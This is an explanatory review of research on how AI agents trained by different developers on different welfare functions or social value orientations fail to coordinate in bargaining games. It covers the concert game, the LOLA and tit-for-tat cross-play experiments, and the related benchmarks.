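**Several efficient outcomes.** Stastny and colleagues give the examples of trade, international treaties and out-of-court settlements, where an agreement can leave everyone better off than no agreement but the parties prefer different terms. Bargaining is important wherever the parties cannot easily replace each other, as with two merging firms or two countries that share a river. In many markets, competition leaves little to negotiate. For example, a buyer who can get the same part from twenty sellers will pay roughly the market price.

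The asymmetric concert game shows that welfare functions can recommend different outcomes, and better engineering would not remove this difference. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which relates game theory to reinforcement learning, compares maximising the product of the agents' gains with equalising their proportional gains. It describes the choice between them as one "of axiom rather than of optimiser".

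Even a small divergence can prevent an agreement. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, if the European Union insists on the Nash tariff of 0.33 and the cautious candidate country insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff of 0.38, they reach no agreement, even though the tariffs differ by only 0.05.

The best objection to this premise is that the parties could pay each other. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2023) develops a method for multi-step games. At each step, the agents take the joint action with the highest total payoff, and side payments then adjust what each receives.

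In a two-player game, each player's share is half of the highest total payoff plus half of the lead it could guarantee itself over a hostile opponent. In the asymmetric concert game, the highest total is 5 and neither player can guarantee a lead, so each should receive 2.5, and player 1 again pays 1.5. If player 1 also got a payoff of 1 from hearing Bach alone, it could guarantee a lead of 1. The shares would then be 3 and 2, and the payment would fall to 1.

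Where such payments are possible, they largely remove the problem for two agents. But both agents need the authority to pay and a common currency, and their principals must accept that a unit of money matters equally to each of them. Chen and colleagues define two versions of the fair share, which always coincide for two players but can differ for three or more. In their experiments, the two versions usually identified the same players as stronger, but sometimes gave substantially different payments. Developers who all agreed to use side payments could therefore still disagree about the amounts.

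Developers may train their agents on different welfare functions, since each of the main ones has serious defenders and the earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues describes the experimental evidence on which one people prefer as inconclusive. Developers might still converge for practical reasons. The draft's experiments use a utilitarian function and one that penalises inequality, largely because standard reinforcement-learning methods can optimise them. A total payoff is the sum of the rewards at each step, while the Nash function multiplies two long-run totals and is harder to break down step by step. Convenience could make many agents utilitarian by default. However, a principal in player 2's position would then get 1 instead of 2 and would have a reason to use a less convenient method.

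Shared training data is a stronger reason to expect convergence, at least among language models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models' responses to open-ended prompts were on average 71% to 82% similar, depending on the pair of models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) suggests several causes, including overlapping web data, training to predict the next piece of text, and similar fine-tuning.

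Evidence also comes from the battle of the sexes, a game very like the concert game. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models each play 50 rounds of it against a copy of itself. When the prompt asked only for an action, three of the four, from two model families, coordinated on player A's favourite outcome in almost every round. No one had told them to favour player A, so they may have shared a convention, but they may also have been choosing the option that the prompt listed first.

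The evidence for general convergence is weaker than it looks. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to different prompts, which have little in common, so much of the measured similarity came from answering the same question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026 models became more repetitive but not more like one another overall. Models that write alike could still disagree about fairness, and *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that older models from different developers favoured different ways of dividing goods.

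The convention in the battle of the sexes was also fragile. Asking the models to reason step by step moved three of the four further from equilibrium play and one closer to it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that player B began to push for the outcome it preferred. A principal whose agent is usually player B would have an incentive to encourage this.

**Talking after they meet may not prevent a clash between agents.** If their interests are identical, one can announce what it will do and the other can follow, since neither has a reason to lie or deviate. An announcement can also work in the concert game. If player 2 is sure that player 1 will go to Bach, its best response is to go there too. But each player would prefer to be the one that makes the announcement, and each has a reason to ignore the other's.

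The earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues makes a similar point about agents that announce which outcomes they would accept. In a pure coordination game, an agent loses nothing by accepting every good outcome. In the concert game, an agent that accepts either concert will end up at its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. A principal who expects others to build flexible agents therefore has a reason to build a stubborn one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that communication may also be too slow or expensive for some decisions.

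A more optimistic view is that capable agents will not pass up a deal that benefits both sides. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) offers some support from simulated price negotiations in supply chains. Across conditions, the strongest group of models achieved 97.4% to 99.9% of the maximum joint gain, and the weakest group achieved 72.6% to 100%. Greater skill evidently helps agents find a deal that both will accept, but it may not help if their training has left them with no such deal.

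Clifton argues that greater capabilities would not be enough to prevent all conflict between agents. Advanced agents might be able to prevent conflicts caused by secrecy or mistrust by letting others inspect copies of them, or by building successors that are certain to honour a treaty. But agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to, and their commitments may then be incompatible.

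The concert game shows how this could happen to agents that reason well. Suppose each must commit to one concert and cares only about its own payoff. If player 1 thinks there is a probability q that player 2 has committed to Stravinsky, it expects 4(1 − q) from Bach and 2q from Stravinsky, so Bach is better whenever q is below two thirds. Likewise, Stravinsky is better for player 2 whenever it thinks the probability that player 1 has committed to Bach is below two thirds. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either concert, both will commit to their own favourite and get nothing. To avoid this, they need better information about each other, which greater intelligence may or may not provide.

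Clifton warns that a stronger ability to make commitments could even increase this risk. One possible safeguard is a commitment to bargain again if the original demands prove incompatible, but both sides must have prepared for it. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that people cannot safely leave the problem to the AI systems, and that developers are better placed to coordinate a solution.

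## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether normative disagreement stops learning agents from cooperating. They trained agents in separate runs, some on one welfare function and some on another, and then had them play together. They also trained agents by a method that uses no welfare function, to see whether incompatible policies would emerge anyway. Both methods had already produced cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so a failure to cooperate would be hard to attribute to selfishness alone.

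The simplest test used the asymmetric concert game, with payoffs of (4, 1) at Bach and (2, 2) at Stravinsky, repeated over many evenings.

### Tit-for-tat for any welfare function

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. In most games no action is labelled "cooperate", so an agent has to learn what counts as cooperation. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat, a method from 2017, does this by reinforcement learning. The original version defines cooperation as maximising total payoff. Stastny and colleagues generalised it so that a developer can supply any welfare function.

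1. Before the agents meet, the developer trains a pair of cooperative policies, one for each player, that together maximise the chosen welfare function. The developer also trains a punishment policy, which makes the partner's payoff as low as possible.
2. During play, the agent follows its cooperative policy. After each round it compares what its partner received with what the partner would have received by taking the cooperative action. It adds any gain to a running total called the debit.
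3. If the debit shows that the partner is defecting, the agent switches to the punishment policy. It simulates up to 20 rounds ahead to work out how long the punishment must last, and afterwards returns to cooperation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting against a cooperator raises the debit by 1, and one round of punishment is enough to cancel the gain.

The method discourages partners from profiting at the agent's expense, but it has no response to a partner whose deviation hurts both players, as can happen in the concert game. Suppose player 1 is utilitarian and expects both players to go to Bach, but player 2 goes to Stravinsky. Player 2 gets 0 instead of the 1 it would have got under the plan. Because player 2 lost by deviating, the debit does not rise and player 1 keeps going to Bach.

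### A substitute for the egalitarian function

Some of the agents maximised the utilitarian function. As its rival, Stastny and colleagues used an inequity-averse function, a convenient substitute for the egalitarian one. It is the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality:

V₁ + V₂ − β × (expected size of e₁ − e₂)

V₁ and V₂ are the players' long-run payoffs, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The terms e₁ and e₂ are running totals of each player's rewards, in which older rewards gradually count for less. These totals allow for turn-taking, whereas a penalty that compared only single-round rewards would apply every round to two players who took turns being ahead.

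The choice of β determines which outcome scores highest in the concert game. Player 1 never earns less than player 2, and if the players go to Bach a fraction p of the time, their average payoffs differ by 3p. The score per evening is then 4 + p − 3βp. It is highest when the players always go to Stravinsky if β is above one third, as under the egalitarian function, and when they always go to Bach if β is below one third, as under the utilitarian function. No value of β makes an even split between the two concerts the only best outcome.

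The inequity-averse function does not always match the egalitarian one, however. In the game where the two meetings are worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), maximising the egalitarian function means choosing the second meeting a third of the time, but maximising an inequity-averse function with β = 0.5 means never choosing it. If β is above 1, taking a point away from whoever is ahead can even raise the inequity-averse score although nobody gains, because the total falls by 1 and the penalty falls by β.

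The penalty adapts an idea from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), in which each agent's reward falls when its earnings differ from those of others. In one experiment, groups of five agents penalized for earning more than others reached a stable arrangement in which two of them kept cleaning up waste for everyone's benefit. This kind of penalty can backfire when agents are unequal, as in an asymmetric bargaining problem. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) tested it in an apple-harvesting game where some agents earned more than others. As the low earners fell behind, they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples.

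### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) takes a different approach to cooperation. In its method, LOLA, each agent maximises only its own payoff but accounts for how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns.

A policy's behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. The two players' parameters are θ₁ and θ₂, and player 1's expected payoff is V₁(θ₁, θ₂). If player 1 is an ordinary learner, it repeatedly makes small changes to θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁, treating θ₂ as fixed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners usually end up defecting.

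A LOLA agent instead assumes that its partner is about to take one ordinary learning step, Δθ₂, and tries to maximise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). To a first approximation, this leads to the following change in θ₁ at each step:

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to each player's parameters, and δ and η are step sizes. The term before the plus sign is ordinary learning. In the term after it, ∇₂V₁ measures how much player 1's payoff depends on player 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how player 1 can change the direction in which player 2 learns. Their product moves player 1 towards behaviour that teaches player 2 to act in player 1's interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, reciprocating does this because it gives the partner a higher payoff for cooperating, and two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat.

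LOLA's assumption that the partner is an ordinary learner is false when both agents use LOLA. As *COLA* (2022) explains, each agent then expects to steer the other without having to adapt to being steered itself. LOLA also has no rule for choosing among several cooperative outcomes. In the concert game, either player can gain by teaching the other to come to its own favourite concert, so the result may depend on the random initial parameters.

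### Forty training runs in the concert game

The earlier draft by Stastny and colleagues reports average payoffs from 40 training runs of each kind. The last column of the table, the share of evenings on which the players met, is calculated from these payoffs. When the players meet at either concert, player 1's payoff plus twice player 2's payoff is 6, so the share is the average of that sum divided by 6.

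| Agents | Partner | Player 1 | Player 2 | Evenings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | same run | 2.69 | 1.34 | 90% |
| LOLA | another run | 1.30 | 0.70 | 45% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | same run | 3.97 | 1.01 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both utilitarian | another run | 3.87 | 0.97 | 97% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | same run | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse | another run | 2.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
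| Tit-for-tat, one of each | another run | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

Tit-for-tat agents with different welfare functions never met, regardless of which player had which function. Agents with the same function met almost every evening, even when they came from different training runs. Separate training by itself therefore did little harm, and nearly all of the loss came from the difference in welfare functions.

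The mixed pairs failed completely, which is not surprising because this form of tit-for-tat does not react to a missed meeting. The experiment does confirm that a method designed for cooperation can produce such agents.

The 97% figure is somewhat inflated. Stastny and colleagues mention that training on the utilitarian function sometimes produced a pair that went to Stravinsky instead, and that they discarded those policies. A company could screen its agents the same way, since the check requires only self-play, but it would have to know that the check was necessary.

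The LOLA result is more informative because nobody chose a welfare function for these agents. Each agent had a very simple policy that set its chance of going to either concert according to what both players had done the evening before. Such policies allow the players to go always to Bach, always to Stravinsky, or to alternate, and most training pairs settled close to one of these three patterns. The corresponding payoffs, (4, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 1.5), happen to be the best outcomes under the utilitarian, inequity-averse and Nash functions, respectively.

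When LOLA agents from different runs played together, they met on only 45% of evenings and received payoffs of (1.30, 0.70). These results are almost identical to those of the game's mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses independently at random. In that equilibrium, player 1 goes to Bach with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 1/3, and each player's probabilities make the other indifferent between the concerts. They meet on four evenings in nine, or 44%, and their expected payoffs are (4/3, 2/3), or about (1.33, 0.67). Agents that had learned to coordinate with their own partners therefore did no better with strangers than players who choose independently with these probabilities.

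This may be because the LOLA agents in self-play met at Bach and at Stravinsky in roughly 45% of rounds each, according to the averages in the table. If two policies from different runs each choose Bach about half the time and ignore each other, they will match about half the time. The LOLA policies did react to their partners, but this evidently did not help agents from different runs coordinate. The draft's explanation is that LOLA may produce strategies that punish any departure from the pattern a pair has settled on, so two agents with different patterns punish each other.

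In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, LOLA agents from different runs all cooperated. Both experiments used the same method and paired agents from separate runs, but only the concert game involved a choice between cooperative outcomes.

Strictly speaking, the LOLA failures do not meet the 2021 definition of normative disagreement, which requires agents trained on inconsistent welfare functions. The researchers therefore sorted the agents by the welfare function that each pair's outcome happened to maximise. The failures also resemble those of Hanabi agents with incompatible private codes, except that in the concert game the principals would care which convention prevailed.

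### Comparing different games

The November 2021 paper by Stastny and colleagues added two games played on a grid. Payoffs in different games are not directly comparable, and judging every outcome by a single welfare function would have prejudged the dispute. The researchers therefore used a normalised score. For each welfare function w in the set used for the experiment, they calculated

(w of the outcome − w of failure) / (best attainable w − w of failure)

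and kept the highest result. Failure here means a specified breakdown of cooperation, such as going to different concerts.

In the concert game, always meeting at Bach scores 1 because it is optimal under the utilitarian function. Always meeting at Stravinsky also scores 1 because it is optimal under the inequity-averse function, and never meeting scores 0. A low score therefore means the outcome is poor under every welfare function in the set, but a principal may still be dissatisfied with an outcome that scores high.

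The score also depends on which functions are in the set, so an efficient compromise can look like a slight failure. With β at 0.5, an even split between the concerts scores 0.9 by the utilitarian function and about 0.94 by the inequity-averse one, so its normalised score is 0.94. It would score 1 if the set included the Nash function.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the original Coin Game, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the two asymmetric bargaining problems, scores fell mildly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones.

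### When honest disagreement looks like cheating

In the original Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid and collect red and blue coins. Any coin earns the player who collects it 1 point, but if red takes a blue coin, blue loses 2 points, and vice versa. Each player is tempted to take every coin, but both do better if they collect only their own colour. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is little doubt about what cooperation means.

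Stastny and colleagues designed an asymmetric version to combine this kind of temptation with a dispute about fairness. Two coins appear at a time. Both players must step on the Cooperation coin together to collect it, and it benefits one more than the other. Only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. The total payoff is highest if the players always collect the Cooperation coin. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the less favoured player may sometimes take a Disagreement coin instead.

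An example with invented numbers shows how welfare functions can disagree. Suppose a Cooperation coin gives red 3 points and blue 1, and a blue Disagreement coin gives blue 2. Always taking the Cooperation coin yields the highest total, so a utilitarian function prefers it. If blue instead takes its own coin half the time, both players average 1.5 points, and an inequity-averse function with β above one half prefers this outcome.

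Suppose red is a utilitarian tit-for-tat agent and blue is an inequity-averse one. The first time blue takes its own coin, it gets 2 points where red's plan would have given it 1. Red adds a point to the debit, as it would if blue were cheating. Blue is following an impartial standard, but red's calculation includes only blue's gain, not the reason for it.

In the experiments, the tit-for-tat agents classified some of their partners' actions as defection and punished them, although the partners were trying to maximise an impartial welfare function. An agent can punish severely in this game by waiting. If red refuses to pick up a red Disagreement coin, blue cannot take it either, and blue cannot collect the Cooperation coin alone. With perfect punishment, both players score nothing.

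The damage depended on which player had which function, with mixed pairs scoring 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other. This is probably because a less favoured player who is utilitarian never takes the extra coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. In the concert game, swapping the players' functions did not help.

Stastny and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, punishment can also turn a brief clash in a repeated game into a permanent one. Suppose each agent follows a plan that maximises its welfare function, and responds to any departure by minimising its partner's payoff for ever. In self-play nobody departs from the plan, so the threat is never carried out and the policies are still optimal. In cross-play, one agent eventually does something the other's plan does not allow. The other punishes it, and the first agent treats this punishment as a departure and punishes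 in turn. From then on, neither gets more than the lowest payoff its partner could have forced on it.

In the concert game that limit is 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, but both get nothing, because player 1 punishes by going to Bach and player 2 punishes by going to Stravinsky. An observer could not tell from their choices whether they were punishing each other or just insisting on their own plans.

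### Limits of the experiments

All the games had two players, and the agents were small. In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents used neural networks with layers of 64 units and a memory of 16, and the LOLA agents used only a short table of probabilities. Larger agents might learn to recognise a deadlock and try something else, but these training methods would not reward them for it, because each agent practises only with partners from its own run.

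The tit-for-tat agents needed to know their partner's rewards during play as well as in training, because they could not otherwise calculate what the partner had gained. Real negotiators often conceal what an agreement is worth to them, so an agent could mistake a cooperative partner for a cheat even if both used the same welfare function.

Choosing the two welfare functions by hand made the result in the concert game as bad as possible. The utilitarian and inequity-averse functions are maximized at opposite extremes, whereas utilitarian agents paired with Nash agents would still have met every second evening. The zero in the table shows that complete failure is possible, but it does not estimate how much two typical companies would lose.

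The LOLA evidence from the asymmetric Coin Game is weak. Nearly all the learned policies were close to the egalitarian outcome. For comparison, the researchers labelled those slightly nearer the utilitarian outcome "utilitarian", and they report that pairing the two groups caused little additional failure. They also discarded runs in which neither agent became competent at collecting coins. The strongest evidence of disagreement in that game therefore comes from the tit-for-tat agents, whose welfare functions the researchers had chosen.

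Averages over training runs can also mislead. Wolski and colleagues compared different implementations of one training method in a fully cooperative game and found that cross-play scores tended to cluster around several separate levels, so a test with few runs could miss some of them. The same problem is likely in the concert game, where LOLA pairs settled on three distinct patterns. An average of (1.30, 0.70) may describe very few of the actual pairings.

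### Later tests

Nobody appears to have replicated the 2021 experiments, and there are few cross-play tests in bargaining games from 2025 and 2026. Training methods have since changed. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. That study used Advantage Alignment, a successor that needs less computation and adjusts each learning step according to how well recent actions turned out for both the agent and its partner.

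Later work suggests that separate companies could have trouble even where they agree on what cooperation means. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) paired agents trained by different successors to LOLA in a version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents trained by one of these methods, Shaper, scored about 16.5 with one another, and agents trained by another, M-FOS, scored about 16.3. When the two kinds met, the Shaper agents scored 7.3 and the M-FOS agents 5.1. Stastny and colleagues always paired agents trained by the same method, so their good results in the Prisoner's Dilemma may not carry over to companies that use different ones. It would also be hard to tell from a low score alone whether two companies' agents disagreed about fairness or had just learned in different ways.

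The closest existing benchmark is *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of tests in which agents meet unfamiliar partners. One test is a repeated game of Bach or Stravinsky, with partners that always insist on Bach, always insist on Stravinsky, or alternate. An agent does well by recognising a stubborn partner and giving way, or by keeping to its own preference when the partner accepts it. The game tests how well one side adapts, but it does not show what happens when two companies both submit stubborn agents.

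In a similar game, *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) paired two simulated humans of the same stubborn type. Each held to its own favourite option, so both got nothing. The same players did very well against learning agents, which gave way to them. Neither player had a welfare function, so self-interest was enough to cause this deadlock.

Other recent studies include parts of the 2021 experiment but not its central step. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, created an "Unfair Coins" game in which coins of one colour appear more often, so that efficiency and fairness diverge. Each agent estimates its own return and the group's average. When improving one would reduce the other, the agent works on whichever is lower and removes the part of the learning step that would reduce the other. Under certain assumptions,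 including that all the agents use this method, everyone's returns converge to the same value. Two companies that have not consulted each other cannot assume that their agents use the same method.

*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) compares the same four welfare functions as the concert example for two agents planning routes. A shared mechanism selects the plan for both agents, which prevents mismatched decisions. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) mention that players could aim for the largest total or the best result for the worst-off, but they tested only self-interested players. With fairly small changes, their benchmark could be used to test normative disagreement.

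Cross-play between language models has so far given more encouraging results. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired four models with one another in a battle of the sexes game. When the prompt asked only for an action, eleven of the twelve pairings settled mostly or entirely on player A's favourite outcome, whichever model was player A. In the negotiations studied in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), pairs of different models did better than pairs of the same model when the parties' goals conflicted most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8% joint efficiency, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played a copy of itself. These results are evidence against the idea that models from separate developers will generally clash. However, neither study gave the models different welfare functions, so the results do not show what would happen if developers trained them towards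 different standards of fairness.

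## Social value orientation as a source of the same failure

Many developers of cooperative agents add other players' rewards, with some weight, to the agent's own instead of choosing a welfare function, so that the agent also gains when others do. Agents from two such developers can fail to coordinate in the concert game, just as a utilitarian and an egalitarian agent do, even if both developers chose the same weight.

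Psychologists call this weight a person's social value orientation. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that some people try to maximise their own result, some the combined result, some the other person's, and competitive people their lead over the other person. According to *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), McClintock placed such motives on a ring in 1972, so an angle can represent each one. At 0° a person cares only about their own result, at 45° about both results equally, and at 90° only about the other person's. A negative angle means wanting the other person to do badly. Researchers have begun to measure these orientations in language models.

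### Two formulas for the same angle

Madhushani and colleagues train agents to maximise a weighted sum, where θ is the orientation:

own payoff × cos θ + average payoff of the others × sin θ

The ratio of the two weights, tan θ, is how many of its own points the agent would give up for one more point to the others. At 45°, it would give up one.

Unlike a welfare function, this formula scores outcomes for one agent rather than the group, and it need not be impartial. If player 1 has an orientation of 20°, the formula scores (4, 1) at 4.10 and the swapped profile (1, 4) at 2.31. It is impartial only at 45°, where the weights are equal and the agent ranks outcomes by total payoff, as a utilitarian would. Most clashes between orientations therefore fall outside the 2021 definition of normative disagreement, although they can cause the same losses.

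McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle differently. They first calculate a reward angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent then maximises

own reward − w × (difference between the target angle and the reward angle)

where the difference is always positive and w sets the size of the penalty. Here the orientation is a target for how rewards should be divided. A target of 45° means equal rewards, not the largest total. A target of 0° is not plain selfishness either, because the penalty grows as the others' share of the rewards rises.

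In the asymmetric concert game, meeting at Bach gives player 1 a reward of 4 and player 2 a reward of 1, while meeting at Stravinsky gives each player 2. Suppose two developers both choose 45°, but player 1's developer uses the weighted sum and player 2's uses the penalty. Player 1 prefers Bach because the total reward is 5 instead of 4. Player 2 prefers Stravinsky because its own reward is higher there and the two rewards are equal. If each goes to the concert it prefers, they never meet, although both developers could describe their agents as prosocial with an orientation of 45°.

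Some newer methods add more settings. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines an altruism angle with a separate preference for fairness, so two developers could agree on the angle and still differ on fairness.

### Which orientations are compatible

Even if both developers use the weighted sum, some pairs of angles lead the players to prefer different outcomes. Moving from Bach to Stravinsky takes two points from player 1 and gives one to player 2. Player 1 therefore prefers Stravinsky only if it values a point for player 2 at more than two of its own, which requires tan θ above 2, or θ above about 63.4°. Moving from Stravinsky to Bach takes one point from player 2 and gives two to player 1, so player 2 prefers Bach if tan θ is above one half, or θ is above about 26.6°.

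The table shows what happens if each agent simply goes to the concert it prefers.

| | Player 2 below 26.6° | Player 2 above 26.6° |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 below 63.4° | Rival claims: each goes to its own favourite; 0, 0 | Both go to Bach; 4, 1 |
| Player 1 above 63.4° | Both go to Stravinsky; 2, 2 | Mutual deference: each goes to the other's favourite; 0, 0 |

Two agents at 10° fail to coordinate because they make rival claims, and two at 80° fail because they defer to each other. But a completely selfish player 1 and a completely altruistic player 2 always meet at Bach. If the angles are drawn at random between 0° and 90°, about 58% of pairs agree. If both agents must have the same angle, only 41% of pairs agree, because they do so only when that angle lies between 26.6° and 63.4°. Giving agents the same orientation can thus make a clash more likely, unless the shared angle is moderate.

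Two agents are certain to agree when their angles add up to 90°. If player 1 has an angle of 30°, it weights its own payoff by cos 30° and player 2's by sin 30°. If player 2 has an angle of 60°, it weights player 1's payoff by sin 60°, which equals cos 30°, and its own by cos 60°, which equals sin 30°. Both agents are therefore maximising the same quantity, so they rank the outcomes of every game identically. Agents with equal angles are certain to agree only at 45°.

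The guarantee also requires both developers to measure payoffs in the same units. Tripling player 2's payoffs, as in an earlier example, changes the thresholds to 33.7° for player 1 and 56.3° for player 2, so two agents at 45° both switch from Bach to Stravinsky. If only player 2's developer uses the tripled numbers, the agents go to different concerts.

More altruism solves the Prisoner's Dilemma but not the bargaining problem in the concert game. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, any agent above 26.6° prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does, so two such agents always cooperate. In the concert game, meeting at either place scores above zero for every angle from 0° to 90°, and missing scores zero, so both meetings remain equilibria. For example, two agents at 70° score Bach at 2.3 and 4.1 respectively, and both score Stravinsky at 2.6. Each now prefers the other's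 original favourite, so they still disagree about where to meet. Either would go to whichever concert it expected its partner to attend, but they have no way to select one.

Spite can remove the equilibrium at Bach. If player 2's angle is between −45° and about −14°, it still wants to meet at Stravinsky, but it would rather miss player 1 than meet at Bach, because it dislikes player 1's 4 points there more than it values its own 1 point. Stravinsky is then player 2's best choice whatever player 1 does. A self-interested player 1 that knows this will go there too, so player 2 gets its favourite outcome because it is willing to give up its own point at Bach.

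### Diverse agents that learn together

Experiments with agents of different orientations have mostly found that diversity helps. McKee and colleagues drew on interdependence theory from social psychology, which holds that people adjust a game's payoffs for how they feel about others' results before responding to them. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five to play each episode. One game was HarvestPatch, where apples regrow only if the players leave some in each patch. The other was Cleanup, where apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a river.

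For each game, the researchers trained 12 populations in which every agent had the same target angle and 80 in which the angles varied around an average. This table gives the average total reward for some of these populations, along with an equality score that is 1 when all agents earn the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | Equality | Cleanup: total | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
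| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The uniformly altruistic populations earned high totals but divided them very unequally. Every agent preferred that the others have the apples, but someone had to take them. Most agents learned to support the group while a few specialised in collecting the rewards. The concert game has the same problem of mutual deference, which these agents resolved by dividing roles during training. But *SocialJax* (2025), a set of tests for agents in social dilemmas, reports that strong altruism can leave agents collecting no apples at all in similar harvest games.

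Overall, the varied populations had a higher median reward than the uniform ones, 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. However, this comparison mixes the effect of diversity with that of the average angle, since no uniform population had an angle of 75°. At 45°, the only average that both kinds of population shared, diversity made little difference to total rewards. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of angles went with somewhat higher median rewards in HarvestPatch when the average angle was high, but the researchers found no significant such effect in Cleanup.

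### Why a mismatch at deployment is different

These agents had a long time to adapt to each other. Two agents at 20° could also adapt to each other in the concert game. They would choose different concerts at first, but if player 2 happened to try Bach often enough, player 1 would have no reason to switch, and player 2 would learn that meeting there was better than missing each other. By the end of training they would meet every evening, despite preferring different concerts.

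Another company's pair with the same angles might settle on Stravinsky. If player 1 from the first company then meets player 2 from the second, each follows the convention it learned in training, and they go to different concerts. The LOLA agents in the previous section failed in much this way, although each maximised only its own payoff. Compatible angles reduce the risk because both agents then prefer the same concert, but they do not eliminate it. Stastny and colleagues found that even training on the utilitarian function sometimes produced a pair that went to Stravinsky.

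McKee and colleagues tested agents only with members of their own population, so their results are closer to self-play than to cross-play. Diverse training might still prepare an agent for strangers, if it learns to recognise what kind of partner it has met. To test this, Madhushani and colleagues trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in each of three two-player games, then stopped their learning. They trained a new agent, which maximised only its own reward, against these four and then tested it with unfamiliar partners from the Melting Pot collection. For comparison, they trained another agent against four purely selfish ones.

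The scores below run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best in each test, averaged over the tests.

| Game | Practised with diverse orientations | Practised with selfish agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |

In Stag Hunt, both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating alone earns nothing. The agent that practised with diverse partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, which gave it a small advantage. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned to always defect because none of its four practice partners had learned to retaliate.

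Chicken is the closest of the three to the concert game. Two drivers head towards each other, and each would rather the other swerved. If neither does, both get the worst result. The agent learned to swerve for stubborn partners and to drive straight at those that usually swerved. This flexibility should prevent some clashes between companies, but the agent scored lower on average than the agent with selfish practice partners. The researchers attribute the lower score partly to how it treated partners that swerved about 40% of the time.

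The differences are small and come from three training runs, and all three games are symmetric. No study appears to have trained agents towards different orientations in separate runs and then paired them in an asymmetric bargaining problem.

### Learners with different moral rewards

Developers may also train agents on moral principles that no angle captures. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), pairs of simple learners played 10,000 rounds of a social dilemma, and the researchers repeated each pairing 100 times. A utilitarian learner's reward was the total payoff. A rule-following learner lost 5 points whenever it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round. A kind learner gained 5 points for cooperating with anyone, and an equality-minded learner's reward was

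1 − (difference between the payoffs) / (sum of the payoffs)

The utilitarian, rule-following and kind learners cooperated fully with one another in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their principles differ, but cooperation is the right choice under each of them in this game, so the differences did no harm. However, a selfish learner exploited them in every run.

Equality-minded learners did worse: when two of them played the Prisoner's Dilemma, they ended in mutual defection in half the runs. Mutual cooperation paid 3 each and mutual defection 2 each, but both outcomes are perfectly equal, so both gave these learners the full reward of 1. The egalitarian welfare function ranks mutual cooperation higher because the worse-off player gets more. With much longer training, the equality-minded learners eventually cooperated, so part of the failure was slow learning.

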